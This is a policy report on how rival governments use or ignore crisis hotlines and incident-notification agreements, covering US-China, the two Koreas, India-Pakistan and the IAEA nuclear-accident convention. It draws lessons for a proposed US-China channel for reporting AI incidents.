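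As Karson and Koh point out, Beijing did not formally suspend the telephone link in 2022 or 2023, but it made the link unusable by cancelling the talks around it. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States, and Austin asked for a call over the link. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused, and the ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Beijing maintained that the balloon was a civilian craft that had drifted off course. If so, Beijing turned down a direct chance to explain an accident to the Pentagon.

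Most of this record comes from American officials, and calls that go smoothly seldom make the news, so there may have been more successes than the two from 2008 and 2020.

### Why Beijing does not answer

Freeman and McFarland collect several explanations for China's silence, many of them from Chinese strategists. Each has to account for both the call China took in 2020 and the one it refused in 2023.

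One view is that guardrails embolden the stronger side. If a hotline makes an accident near the Chinese coast less dangerous, American forces can operate there more freely, and a code of conduct gives their presence some legitimacy. Freeman and McFarland call this the problem of "seatbelts for speeders". Hu Bo of Peking University adds that Washington and Moscow were military equals, whereas China is weaker and cannot risk being as open. The objection has some force, because the navy that sails close to the other's shore benefits most from preventing collisions. It fits 2001 and 2016, when American equipment was operating near China, but not 2023, when a Chinese craft entered American airspace. It also gave Beijing no reason to refuse Milley's call in 2020, since he was promising restraint. It seems better at explaining why China is slow to negotiate such agreements than why it ignores them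 afterwards.

Crises can also give China leverage. Chinese military writers describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and improve a bargaining position, and answering the phone may ease some of the pressure. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) describes how Beijing withholds defence contacts to show displeasure, then offers to resume them as a concession in return for something else. The refusal of February 2023 and the resumption agreed that November follow this pattern closely. The 2020 call fits less well, unless leverage matters less to a government that thinks it may soon be attacked.

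Freeman and McFarland suggest that the two sides define a crisis differently. In 2020 Beijing thought American military action might be imminent and welcomed a call that clarified American intentions. In 2023 it saw a political quarrel, in which taking the call would have been a favour. This explanation fits both cases, but Freeman and McFarland use them to illustrate it, so the fit is not an independent test. The embassy bombing is a problem for the explanation, because China certainly regarded that as a crisis and Jiang still refused to talk.

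The remaining explanation is that Chinese officials lack the authority to answer. Information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks an accusation of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer before the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That would explain the 12-hour delay in 2001, and why the ship's crew in 2016 could confirm hearing a message but not respond to it. In 2020 Chinese worries had reached Washington before Milley called, so the leadership had probably had time to decide what it wanted to hear. But a lack of authority cannot explain the reply to Austin in 2023. It was a refusal with a reason, which suggests that someone had already decided how to respond.

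The cases suggest that Beijing answers when it fears what may happen next and the caller can offer reassurance or help, as in 2008 and 2020. It refuses when the harm has already happened and the caller wants to explain or complain, as in 1999 and 2023. A handful of cases cannot prove this, but if it is right, Beijing is more likely to answer a warning that a runaway AI system is heading for Chinese networks than an account of the damage afterwards, and American officials should send that warning before they know the cause.

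Beijing also objects to crisis lines more generally, regarding them as a distraction from what it sees as the root of instability, Washington's failure to respect its political system and core interests. A line that runs through a ministry will therefore tend to close when political relations worsen. Washington has also cut military contacts for political reasons. It suspended them and imposed sanctions on arms sales after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015).

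### Talking without recognition, 1955 to 1971

The two governments once kept up a regular exchange in far worse conditions. In 1950 China had warned through intermediaries that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, which divided the peninsula. Washington did not ask Beijing whether the warnings were serious, and China entered the war after American forces crossed.

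From 1955 American and Chinese ambassadors met for talks, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw, although Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing. By some counts President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear attack eight times in those years. The ambassadors reached one formal agreement, on letting civilians go home, and many sessions were reportedly little more than structured shouting matches. The talks stopped for several months in 1958 after a dispute over the rank of the American representative, and resumed during that year's crisis over Taiwan. Despite such gaps, the two governments kept the talks going until Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, visited China in 1971.

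Freeman and McFarland report that the talks are credited with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments. One came in June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan and the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support one. Like Milley's message in 2020, this reassured China about an attack it thought might be coming.

The talks were too slow for an emergency, since the ambassadors met by appointment and had to consult their capitals. They probably lasted because cancelling them would have gained so little. Today's defence talks are a public sign of good relations, so calling them off is a visible protest. The ambassadors met quietly, at a time when nobody would have taken a meeting as a sign of friendship. Freeman and McFarland suggest that low-profile meetings between designated officials could do the same job now.

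### The memorandum of 2026

China often resumes negotiations on crisis lines after a crisis has passed. Talks on the 1998 presidential link began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and the 2020 working group followed a year in which journalists were expelled and a consulate was closed. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, and that Washington should not take them as a promise to answer calls.

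The present round of contact began in September 2025 with a secure video call between the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Dong Jun, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026). The two met in Malaysia soon afterwards, and Hegseth announced that they would set up new military channels. At the policy talks in December, the United States again supported "a wider range" of contacts, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. In May 2026 Hegseth went with President Trump to Beijing, becoming the first American defence chief in decades to join a president's state visit there, the South China Morning Post reported. By July, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith was describing contact between the two armed forces as "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

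At their Washington summit in September 2026, which also produced the AI incident channel, the two governments agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. Neither government has said publicly whether the memorandum would require the militaries to answer calls, a requirement the 2015 annex lacks.

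American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The American side calls the meeting annual, but Chen Xi, a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, said it was only the fourth of its kind. Chen spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation and did not mention a signing. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before their presidents met in Shenzhen, and that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks.

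Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention the memorandum, and by early December neither government had announced a signing.

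## Korea and India-Pakistan: several lines, not all cut at once

The US-China record gives little basis for judging whether a different kind of line would have worked better, because Beijing tended to shut down many of its military contacts together. North and South Korea, and India and Pakistan, allow a closer comparison because each pair has had several lines at once, and some have stopped working while others kept carrying messages during the same dispute.

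### Two sets of lines across the Korean border

The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty. Most of the lines across the border connect the two Korean governments. A separate one connects the North Korean army with UN Command, the American-led force that signed the armistice and still oversees it on the southern side.

North and South Korea had no direct line until September 1971, when they installed two telephones at Panmunjom, the truce village on the border, to arrange Red Cross talks. Moon and Boo (2020), in *Hotline Between Two Koreas*, count 50 lines by 2018. Thirty-three ran through Panmunjom, nine linked the armed forces, six served the railways, one linked the intelligence agencies and one linked the two leaders. According to *The hotlines between North and South Korea* (2018), officials used most of the lines for low-level practical matters.

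The intelligence agencies' line carried one of the few messages in these cases in which a government promptly admitted to an incident. On 29 June 2002 a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean naval vessel and killed six sailors. According to the memoir of Lim Dong-won, a former head of South Korean intelligence, the North quickly sent word that it had not planned the clash, that local lower ranks were solely responsible and that it regretted what had happened. Moon and Boo credit the message with keeping the fighting from spreading, though they call the attack obvious aggression. Seoul could not verify the North's account, but it could at least infer that Pyongyang did not want to go on fighting.

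North Korea shut down its lines with the South seven times between 1976 and 2020, for about 12 years in all, usually in protest. The table covers both sets of lines since 2013.

| Date | Occasion | Lines between the governments | UN Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | UN sanctions after a nuclear test; American-South Korean exercises | North Korea cut them, then restored them later that year | North Korea cut it |
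| February 2016 | South Korea closed the Kaesong industrial park after another nuclear test | North Korea cut them | Already dead |
| 2018 | Talks between the leaders | Back in stages from January to August | Back in July |
| June 2020 | Leaflets that defectors sent into the North | North Korea cut them | Open |
| 2021 | Letters between the leaders | Back in July, unanswered from August to October | Open |
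| April 2023 | North Korea stopped answering and gave no reason | Dead | Open |

### When the UN Command line went dead

North Korea cut the UN Command telephone in March 2013, when it declared the armistice void. It also cut the Red Cross line at Panmunjom and, later that month, the military line the two sides used to clear workers and cargo for Kaesong, a park in the North where South Korean companies employed North Koreans. The World reported that the park still seemed to be running normally. Cutting the line let Pyongyang protest without losing money, but within weeks it withdrew its workers from the park.

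The UN Command line was down for about five years. During that time, UN Command officers walked to the border inside Panmunjom and delivered messages by megaphone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command*. South Korean officials sometimes did the same with a bullhorn after the 2016 cutoff, according to Reuters' *What we know about inter-Korean hotlines, unique symbol for testy ties*. Shouting can get the words across, but the sender gets no acknowledgement and cannot tell whether the message will reach anyone with authority.

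Lines could also fail for non-political reasons. A forest fire destroyed the eastern military line in November 2010, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018), and the line was not restored until August 2018.

When the North cut off Seoul again in June 2020, it kept talking to UN Command. The two sides tested the line twice a day, and UN Command passed 86 messages over it that year, according to Daum's *UNC maintained communication lines with N. Korea throughout 2020*. The air traffic control line also stayed open. South Korean officials kept calling the North on their own line at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. every day but got no answer. The North picked up again on 27 July 2021, after more than 13 months. Dominguez, in *North and South Korea restore military communication lines*, traces the decision to letters the two leaders had been exchanging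 since April.

During that gap, in September 2020, a South Korean fisheries official went missing at sea, and North Korean sailors found him and shot him dead. Moon and Boo argue that a working military line in the Yellow Sea could have prevented the killing. It might have, but the UN Command line was open that day. A direct line would probably have been faster because Seoul could have bypassed an American-led headquarters, but it would have helped only if Seoul had known where the official was and North Korean commanders had been willing to spare him.

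UN Command's line became more important after April 2023, when the North stopped answering Seoul. That July an American soldier, Travis King, ran across the border during a tour of Panmunjom, and UN Command used the line to ask about him. After about two weeks North Korea confirmed receiving the inquiry but said little else. King returned home in September through China, with help from Swedish diplomats. In October 2024 the North Korean army itself telephoned to say that it was about to sever the roads and railways to the South and fortify the border. State media said the call was meant to prevent misjudgement and accidental conflict.

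The simplest explanation for this record is that Pyongyang cuts the line of whichever party it wants to punish. In 2020 its complaint was against Seoul, and only Seoul lost its lines. In 2013 it was also protesting against the armistice and exercises with American forces, and UN Command lost its line too. But North Korea was just as angry about American exercises in 2023 and did not cut UN Command's line. It may have come to value being able to reach the American military without going through Seoul. The UN Command line also carries little except safety and border management matters, so keeping it open does not look like reconciliation. The lines between the two Korean governments multiplied after the summits of 2000 and 2018, so cutting them was a natural way for the North to repudiate those summits.

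### India and Pakistan: the generals' hotline

A hotline connects the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, the army officers who direct each country's forces in the field. In 2021, these officers agreed on a ceasefire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan and two weeks later bombed what it called terrorist infrastructure there. The two countries then fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. They had already cut their diplomatic missions to 30 staff each.

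The Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart but was "brusquely turned down", according to The Free Press Journal's *'Did Attempt To Communicate In Immediate Wake Of Operation Sindoor'* (2025). On the morning of 10 May, as Ghai's staff planned their next moves, Pakistan sent a hotline message asking whether he was willing to talk. They spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop firing from 5 p.m., according to NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak': DGMO On How India, Pak Reached Ceasefire*.

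President Trump announced the ceasefire and the American secretary of state spoke of talks at a neutral site, while India insisted that the two countries had worked it out directly. American pressure may well have made the two governments ready to stop. The hotline's role was narrower and is easier to establish. The two officers who could order their forces to stop used it to agree on a time. India accused Pakistan of breaking the truce within hours, and the next day Ghai sent a hotline message threatening a fierce response to any repeat, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The two officers spoke again on 12 May.

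Ghai's first approach is known only from the Indian side. If it happened as he said, it resembles the Pentagon's failed call to Beijing over the balloon in 2023, because in both cases the caller offered an explanation that the injured party did not want to hear. Pakistan used the same hotline three days later because it wanted something from the call. The generals' hotline also gave the governments no way to discuss the dispute itself. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) was still urging them that September to set up a high-level back channel.

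### The missile of 9 March 2022

Three years before that war, at a time of relative calm, India did not use the hotline, though it had a much stronger reason to. Its air force had accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, damaged some houses and killed nobody. The times below come from Newsweek Pakistan's *Foreign Office urges international community to take notice of incident* (2022).

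- **Wednesday 9 March, 6:43 p.m.** Pakistani air defence picked up a fast object over Indian territory.
- **6:50 p.m.** It came down near the town of Mian Channu in Punjab. Pakistan's foreign ministry then asked India for an explanation.
- **Thursday night** With no explanation from Delhi, Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight on television.
- **Friday evening** India's defence ministry issued a short press statement blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and calling the incident "deeply regrettable".

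India's first known official account was therefore a press release, 48 hours after the missile landed. Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned the Indian chargé d'affaires, the diplomat in charge of the mission, and complained of "simplistic explanations", according to the ministry's *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022).

Unnamed Indian sources later said that India had privately notified Pakistan well before the television briefing. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, objects that no official Indian statement mentions such a message and that the sources would not say when India sent it or to whom. Pakistani officials deny receiving any message by any route. CASS is not neutral, but India could settle the matter by naming a time and a recipient.

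The silence was dangerous. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss. There was little time to warn Pakistan before impact, since its radars tracked the missile for only seven minutes. A call would have mattered most after the missile landed, while Pakistani commanders were deciding what it meant. Indian air force officials spent at least part of that time shutting down their other missile systems to prevent another launch, which was sensible but did nothing to help Pakistani commanders interpret the first one.

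### Why the agreements produced no warning

India and Pakistan had two agreements that seem, from their titles, to cover an accident like this. The 2005 agreement, whose text is in Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), requires three days' notice of planned tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. It does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, and even if it did, India could not have given three days' notice of an accident. The contrast that Kimball (2022) draws in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* between this agreement and India's 48 hours of silence is therefore misplaced.

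The 2007 agreement on accidents comes closer. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accident relating to nuclear weapons that could spread fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. It names the generals' hotline and a link between the two foreign secretaries as the channels to use. But the misfire of an unarmed missile is not obviously an accident relating to nuclear weapons, although a Pakistani official called the BrahMos nuclear-capable. To invoke the agreement, India would have had to concede that its mistake might have led to nuclear war. The Indian government did later tell a court that the misfire could have caused a "warlike situation", in the words of The Wire's headline, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led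 to Warlike Situation*.

The 2007 text also requires a report only from the country that has the accident. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow also requires each side to report unidentified objects on its warning systems. Under a similar rule, Pakistan would have had a reason to send the first message over a hotline.

The agreement may not have been in force. It lasts five years at a time and continues only if both sides extend it. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017) records an extension to 2022, which would have run out in February, about two weeks before the launch. It is unclear whether the governments renewed it, though Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) still includes it among the current arrangements.

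None of this stopped India from calling Pakistan. The hotline was working, and no agreement forbade a courtesy call. One plausible obstacle is that the air force had the facts but the army had the hotline, so the news had to pass between services before anyone could send it. There is no direct evidence for that, and embarrassment or officers' fear for their careers would explain the silence equally well. An Indian inquiry blamed departures from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed three officers in August 2022, according to *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (Kadidal, 2022).

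Pakistan rejected the inquiry and asked for a joint one. According to CISS, another Pakistani think tank, China called for a notification mechanism between India and Pakistan. By 2024 the two countries had agreed on nothing new. The Stimson Center recommends extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles, arguing that prior notice would have let Pakistan prepare for a stray missile. That would help with tests that go wrong, but this launch was not a test, so India would have had no notice to send.

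### Flood warnings without a treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 requires India and Pakistan to warn each other, as early as practicable, of floods that may affect the other side. They normally do this through a commissioner from each country. India declared the treaty "in abeyance" in April 2025, after the killings in Kashmir.

On 24 August, with the treaty still suspended and heavy rain falling on Jammu, India's High Commission in Islamabad sent Pakistan's foreign ministry a diplomatic note. The note, quoted in Yousaf (2025), *Pakistan objects to India bypassing IWT on floods*, gave the river and site (the Tawi at Jammu) and the date and hour, and described the conditions only as "high flood". It was the first flood information India had shared since April. An Indian official said India had acted on humanitarian grounds, not under the treaty.

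Pakistan protested about the route but used the warning. Its Punjab province issued a flood alert and told districts to start their early warning systems. India sent two more warnings the next day, about the Sutlej river. According to The News, the information still started with India's Indus commission, which passed it to the High Commission. The High Commission sent it to Pakistan's foreign ministry, which forwarded it to the weather and disaster agencies. Pakistan's commissioner called the resumption a good omen.

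Earlier alerts had forecast how much water would come and when. Those sent by the detour were "skeletal" and left Pakistani officials to guess at both, according to a report that The Week (2025) summarised. The diplomats who forwarded them could not have supplied the missing forecasts. An AI incident message sent through an embassy would have the same problem unless engineers on both sides had a way to follow it up.

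The limited information also left room for suspicion. In December 2025 Pakistan's deputy prime minister complained of abrupt changes in the flow of the Chenab river. When the Chenab rose again in July 2026, Pakistani media accused India of flooding the country deliberately. NDTV's *"Baseless, Contrary To Facts"* (2026) reports India's reply that monsoon rain was the cause, that Pakistan's own forecasters agreed, and that the flow had not reached the level requiring a special warning. India promised to keep sending high-flood data through diplomatic channels, but the treaty remained in abeyance. While that lasts, India alone decides what counts as a high flood, and Pakistan has no regular data to check India's judgment against.

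### The yearly nuclear lists, and what kept some lines working

India and Pakistan's most dependable exchange requires almost no decisions. An agreement signed in December 1988 forbids each country to attack the other's nuclear installations and requires each to send the other the coordinates of its own every 1 January. They have done so since 1992. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, officials in Islamabad and Delhi simultaneously handed their lists to the other country's diplomats. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to All India Radio's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The two countries also swapped lists of prisoners that day.

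Pakistan first wanted such an agreement because Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, attribute its survival to a shared sense of vulnerability and to its narrow aims, and they warn that adding dams or terrorist threats could wreck it. Critics say the lists are incomplete and by now largely symbolic. Both views can be right, because a list that hardly changes gives the other side very little to exploit, so there is little risk in continuing to send it. Withholding it would also be conspicuous, since everyone expects it on a set date.

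However, routine contact did not ensure a warning in an emergency. India and Pakistan had exchanged lists for the 31st time only two months before the missile launch, but India still sent no warning. The two countries exchange the lists on a set date, and the UN Command tests are a required part of a duty officer's shift. The flood notes needed more judgement, but India's water officials were already monitoring the rivers and had a familiar category, "high flood", to report. After the missile launch, someone had to decide without any such prompt to tell a hostile neighbour about an Indian mistake.

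Whether the caller is at fault also matters. Rain caused the floods, so India could present its warnings as generosity, but calling about the missile meant confessing. North Korea did send something close to a confession in 2002, but it did so after a battle that could easily have grown, and over a secret line that neither government officially acknowledged. India also had a private line in 2022. The difference may be that North Korea expected retaliation and India did not. If so, the Indian officers misjudged how close Pakistan was to firing back.

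## Nuclear accidents: reporting through an international agency

After a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union took almost three days to announce it, and by then other countries had measured the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that requires them to report such accidents. They can report to the countries at risk directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN that promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. When diplomatic relations break down, a government that refuses to talk to an enemy may still report to the agency.

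### How Sweden learned of Chernobyl

On the morning of Monday 28 April, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power plant, found radioactivity that they could not trace and that might have come from their own plant. Managers raised the alert level after about an hour and sent around 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to Kyiv Post. Reports of raised levels reached the national radiation authority at about 10 a.m., and its task force met half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Measurements from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland then matched Forsmark's, and weather analyses showed that the wind had carried the material from the east.

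Sweden's embassy in Moscow told Soviet officials that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. The officials denied it, and when the embassy tried again in the afternoon, it still got no confirmation. Kyiv Post quotes a Swede named Persson, who had concluded that the accident was Soviet and spent those hours afraid of having mistakenly caused a political crisis. That evening the Soviet news agency Tass announced that an accident had damaged a reactor. Christensen (1986), reporting from Moscow for the news agency UPI, called the statement unprecedented. By then, Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark had all reported raised radioactivity.

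The order of events suggests that the measurements forced the announcement, although Moscow might eventually have made one anyway. The embassy reached Soviet officials twice in one day, so a better hotline would not have helped. Those officials had no obligation to tell the truth, and until enough readings accumulated, they could hope that nobody would be sure.

### What the convention requires

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later. EUIdeas' *Learning from Chornobyl?* (2026) describes this as record time.

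The convention covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste stores, and accidents with radioactive material in transport or in use. A government has a duty to report one if it has released radioactive material, or probably will, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), then sets out who tells whom:

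1. The government responsible notifies the IAEA and the states at risk "forthwith". It gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, the exact location.
2. The IAEA immediately informs its members, the parties to the convention, any other state at risk and the relevant international organisations.
3. The government promptly adds what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. The IAEA passes these details on to any member or party that asks.
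4. The government sends updates at intervals and, as far as it reasonably can, answers questions from affected states.

Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list.

The first message does not have to mention the cause, and the later one may give an "assumed" cause, so a government can report before it has finished investigating. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, though the convention leaves each government to get the facts from them. A similar rule for AI would need to cover frontier labs.

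A state must give a year's notice to leave the convention, which makes it hard to escape the duty to report as soon as relations break down. Russia, by contrast, stopped its New START notices a week after suspending that treaty. A government could still break the convention by staying silent, and other states could do little about it. The convention sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice but allows states to opt out, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all did so when they signed.

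### Accidents outside the duty

The convention does not mention nuclear weapons or weapons tests. Its list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face would cover a submarine's reactor, but a warhead that burned in a storage bunker would not be covered.

India complained about this at the time, arguing that radiation crossing a border does the same damage whether its source is civil or military. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a circular that collects the declarations governments made on signing, quotes this view. India signed anyway because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had given a "solemn assurance" that they would notify all accidents. Britain said that it would in practice report accidents to military equipment if the effects might cross a border. In a note in November 1986, China's Resident Representative to the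 IAEA likewise promised voluntary notice of other accidents that might have cross-border effects.

The convention invites these political promises but does not require them. They at least gave India a reason to sign. An AI agreement would probably face the same problem, because armed forces are the least willing to report failures and their failures are the easiest to mistake for attacks.

Italy objected to the threshold and wanted governments to report every accident, including those with effects only inside their own borders. Under the adopted text, the government that has the accident makes the first judgement about whether it could affect other countries, when it knows least and may be most tempted to play it down.

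### The emergency centre in Vienna

The IAEA handles reports through its Incident and Emergency Centre. According to a 2024 IAEA article republished by Energy Jobline (2026), the centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. Its systems have more than 1,500 users in 173 countries and 21 international organisations. National contact points exchange messages with the centre through a dedicated website, and can also use email or fax.

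The contact points are the weak part of the system. In communication tests in 2024, only 42 per cent of them confirmed a test message through the website and the other routes, down from 51 per cent the year before, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). The rate was this low even though the system has carried routine traffic for nearly four decades, no government considers nuclear accidents trivial, and most governments still take part in the larger exercises.

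Tests can also cause false alarms. In February 1988, newsrooms and government offices across Europe heard that another Soviet reactor had failed. Many people blamed a test message from the IAEA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Rumors Alarm West Europe*. The agency denied sending one that day, though one had gone out in January. A Soviet spokesman correctly called the rumours "completely groundless", but Moscow had also denied the accident in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident* reports that the IAEA announced it had received no report, which was reassuring only to people who believed that Moscow would have sent one. Normal readings on other countries' instruments were better evidence than either statement.

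### How often governments have used it

The convention has had few real tests, because few accidents since 1986 have sent significant amounts of radioactivity across a border. The largest was at Fukushima in March 2011, when Japan declared an emergency and the IAEA's centre had information on the first day.

In 2024 the agency learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. That figure does not answer the objection, because it includes suspected events and ones the agency picked up from earthquake alerts or the press, so it is not a count of notifications under the convention. The agency's better argument is that governments report when they don't have to. When a strong earthquake hit Japan on 1 January 2024, a message from the Japanese authorities reached the centre just over an hour later, although the public was in no danger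 from radiation. The IAEA article describes this as best practice. Voluntary messages like this keep officials in the habit of reporting and make a single report seem less like an admission of fault.

Japan was an easy case, though, in both 2011 and 2024, because it had no quarrel with the agency and the world was already watching. A harder case came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Modelling pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was the source, and no government has admitted to the release. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so the duty to notify may not have applied. The episode still suggests that outsiders can detect a release and roughly locate it without an admission.

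### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, in March 2022. The convention does not settle who should report an accident there, because it refers to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine would claim jurisdiction, while Russia has control. The IAEA has reduced the problem by keeping staff at the plant since September 2022. They can see for themselves much of what a notification would contain. The agency also kept staff at Ukraine's four other nuclear sites throughout 2024. Four new observers started work at Zaporizhzhia in September 2026, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

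Early in the war, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the IAEA had done all its work to keep the world informed about Ukraine under the 1986 conventions, which were "being tested like never before", according to the IAEA. The companion convention covers emergency assistance.

Besides passing on messages, the agency now helps maintain local ceasefires in Ukraine so that crews can repair the power lines to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The fighting keeps cutting these lines, and even a reactor that has shut down needs electricity to cool its fuel. In June 2026 Grossi and his team spent a weekend consulting both governments so that a ceasefire would hold while crews cleared mines, according to Xinhua's *IAEA oversees mine-clearing ahead of power line repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2026). By September there had been seven such ceasefires, and Grossi told the agency's board that both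 sides had "engaged constructively", according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The plant lost all its external power again in mid-November. Grossi warned that the danger could grow in winter, according to APA's *Grossi* (2026).

The agency can't stop the shelling, but it has repeatedly arranged measures that required both armies to act. This works partly because each government benefits without having to sign anything with the other. Russia holds the plant and needs it intact, while Ukraine gets independent observers at a site it cannot enter.

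### Iran before and after the suspension

Iran kept the IAEA informed about radiation while Israel and the United States were bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel began the strikes on 13 June, and that day Iranian authorities told the agency that the enrichment site at Natanz had been hit and that radiation levels there had not risen. After the United States joined on 22 June, Iran reported no increase outside the sites.

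However, these messages are weak evidence that Iran would have reported a leak. They were good news, and a government under attack has good reason to send good news about radiation, if only to prevent panic at home. They were also easy to check. Saudi Arabia's nuclear regulator, for example, announced that it had detected no radioactive effects.

In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn earlier strikes on Iran, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September Iran called the demand for routine inspections "irrational" and impracticable under continued attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’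 amid aggression* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

Inspectors have still not entered the sites struck in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency has not been able to verify Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, since the bombing. The agency should normally check such material every month. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war and that inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began.

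Iran did let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 12–15 September 2026. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so a visit reveals little. The location and condition of Iran's own enriched uranium would help anyone planning another strike, and Iran has told the agency that it fears such information could be misused. Secrecy would also suit a government that wanted to build a bomb, so the pattern of access cannot show which motive is stronger. Either way, Iran has withheld the information that bears on its military position, much as Washington and Moscow stopped exchanging treaty data but kept testing their communication lines.

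Iran has given different conditions for letting inspectors return. In November it told the agency that talks could not resume under American threats of attack, which only Washington can withdraw. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it was unwilling to condemn the strikes. He added that Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors to all its sites, as before the war.

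A host for AI incident messages could face a similar demand, since a country that has been attacked may want the host to take its side. Karson and Koh recommend that an AI channel stay out of the question of blame, but doing so does not prevent such demands. Taking a side does not always end cooperation, though. The IAEA's board deplored Russia's actions in Ukraine in March 2022, and Russia admitted the agency's staff six months later.

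The suspension did not end Iran's duties under the Early Notification Convention, and Iran's complaints are mainly about inspections. Its regulators' messages of June 2025 came before the suspension, so it is unclear whether they would still report an accident promptly.

### Why radiation is easier to report than an AI failure

Sweden could measure Soviet fallout on its own soil without Soviet permission. By 2024, 51 countries were regularly sharing radiation readings through an IAEA system. The convention also provides for the agency to study setting up a monitoring system for a country that has no nuclear industry but borders a country with a nuclear programme that has not joined it.

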